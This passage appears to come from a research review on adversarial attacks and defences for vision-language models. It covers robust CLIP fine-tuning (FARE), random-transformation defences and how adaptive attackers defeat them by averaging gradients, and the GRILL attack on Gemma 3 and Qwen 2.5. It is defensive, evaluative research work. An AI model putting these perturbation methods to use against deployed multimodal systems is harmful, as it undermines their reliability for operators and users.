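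*Double Visual Defense* (2025) also trains CLIP on attacked images from the start, which is expensive. Its largest model took about a week to train on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips. FARE is appealing because anyone with a modest budget can fine-tune an encoder and put it into an existing model.

Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that needs less compute, applying strong random transformations to each picture before an ordinary LLaVA processed it. This raised LLaVA's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in this test knew only the model's weights, not the transformations. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over the transformations, a method that has defeated random defences before.

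Estimates of how much robust fine-tuning lowers accuracy on clean images vary with the set-up. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) measured an average accuracy over 14 datasets of 59.5% for FARE and 62.0% for CLIP, a much smaller loss than in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. Clean accuracy may also be too narrow a measure. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on difficult natural variations instead of computed perturbations, in classification, segmentation and question answering, and robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

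### GRILL on vision-language models

GRILL, which adds distances at the hidden layers to an attack on an autoencoder, can also be used to attack vision-language models. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* applies it to Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (8.3 billion), treating each model's raw scores for the next word as the output and its internal activations as the codes. Both models have many layers with singular values close to zero, the condition under which GRILL should help most.

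On Gemma 3, Ramanaik and colleagues attacked 300 pictures separately and compared the model's answers before and after each attack. They measured how similar the answers were with BERT precision and recall, which use a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. GRILL lowered both scores more than five other attacks did, including FDA, though each GRILL step took about 2.5 times as much computation as an FDA step. For Qwen 2.5 they show only example answers, because a full test would have taken too much computation. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

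The advantage appears only with very small perturbations, and the other attacks catch up as larger ones are allowed. The score also measures how much an answer changed, not whether it became wrong. Rewording a correct answer lowers the score somewhat, and a single false word in a long answer may barely affect it. Running the same test with random noise would show how much of the drop comes from rewording.

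The budgets listed for Gemma 3 run from 0.0005 to 0.0009, though the paper's text gives a higher limit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, even 0.0009 is less than a quarter of a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the attacked picture would erase most of the perturbation. The test can still show how sensitive the model is, but an attacker who has to send an ordinary image file would need a larger budget, where GRILL's lead over the other attacks shrinks.
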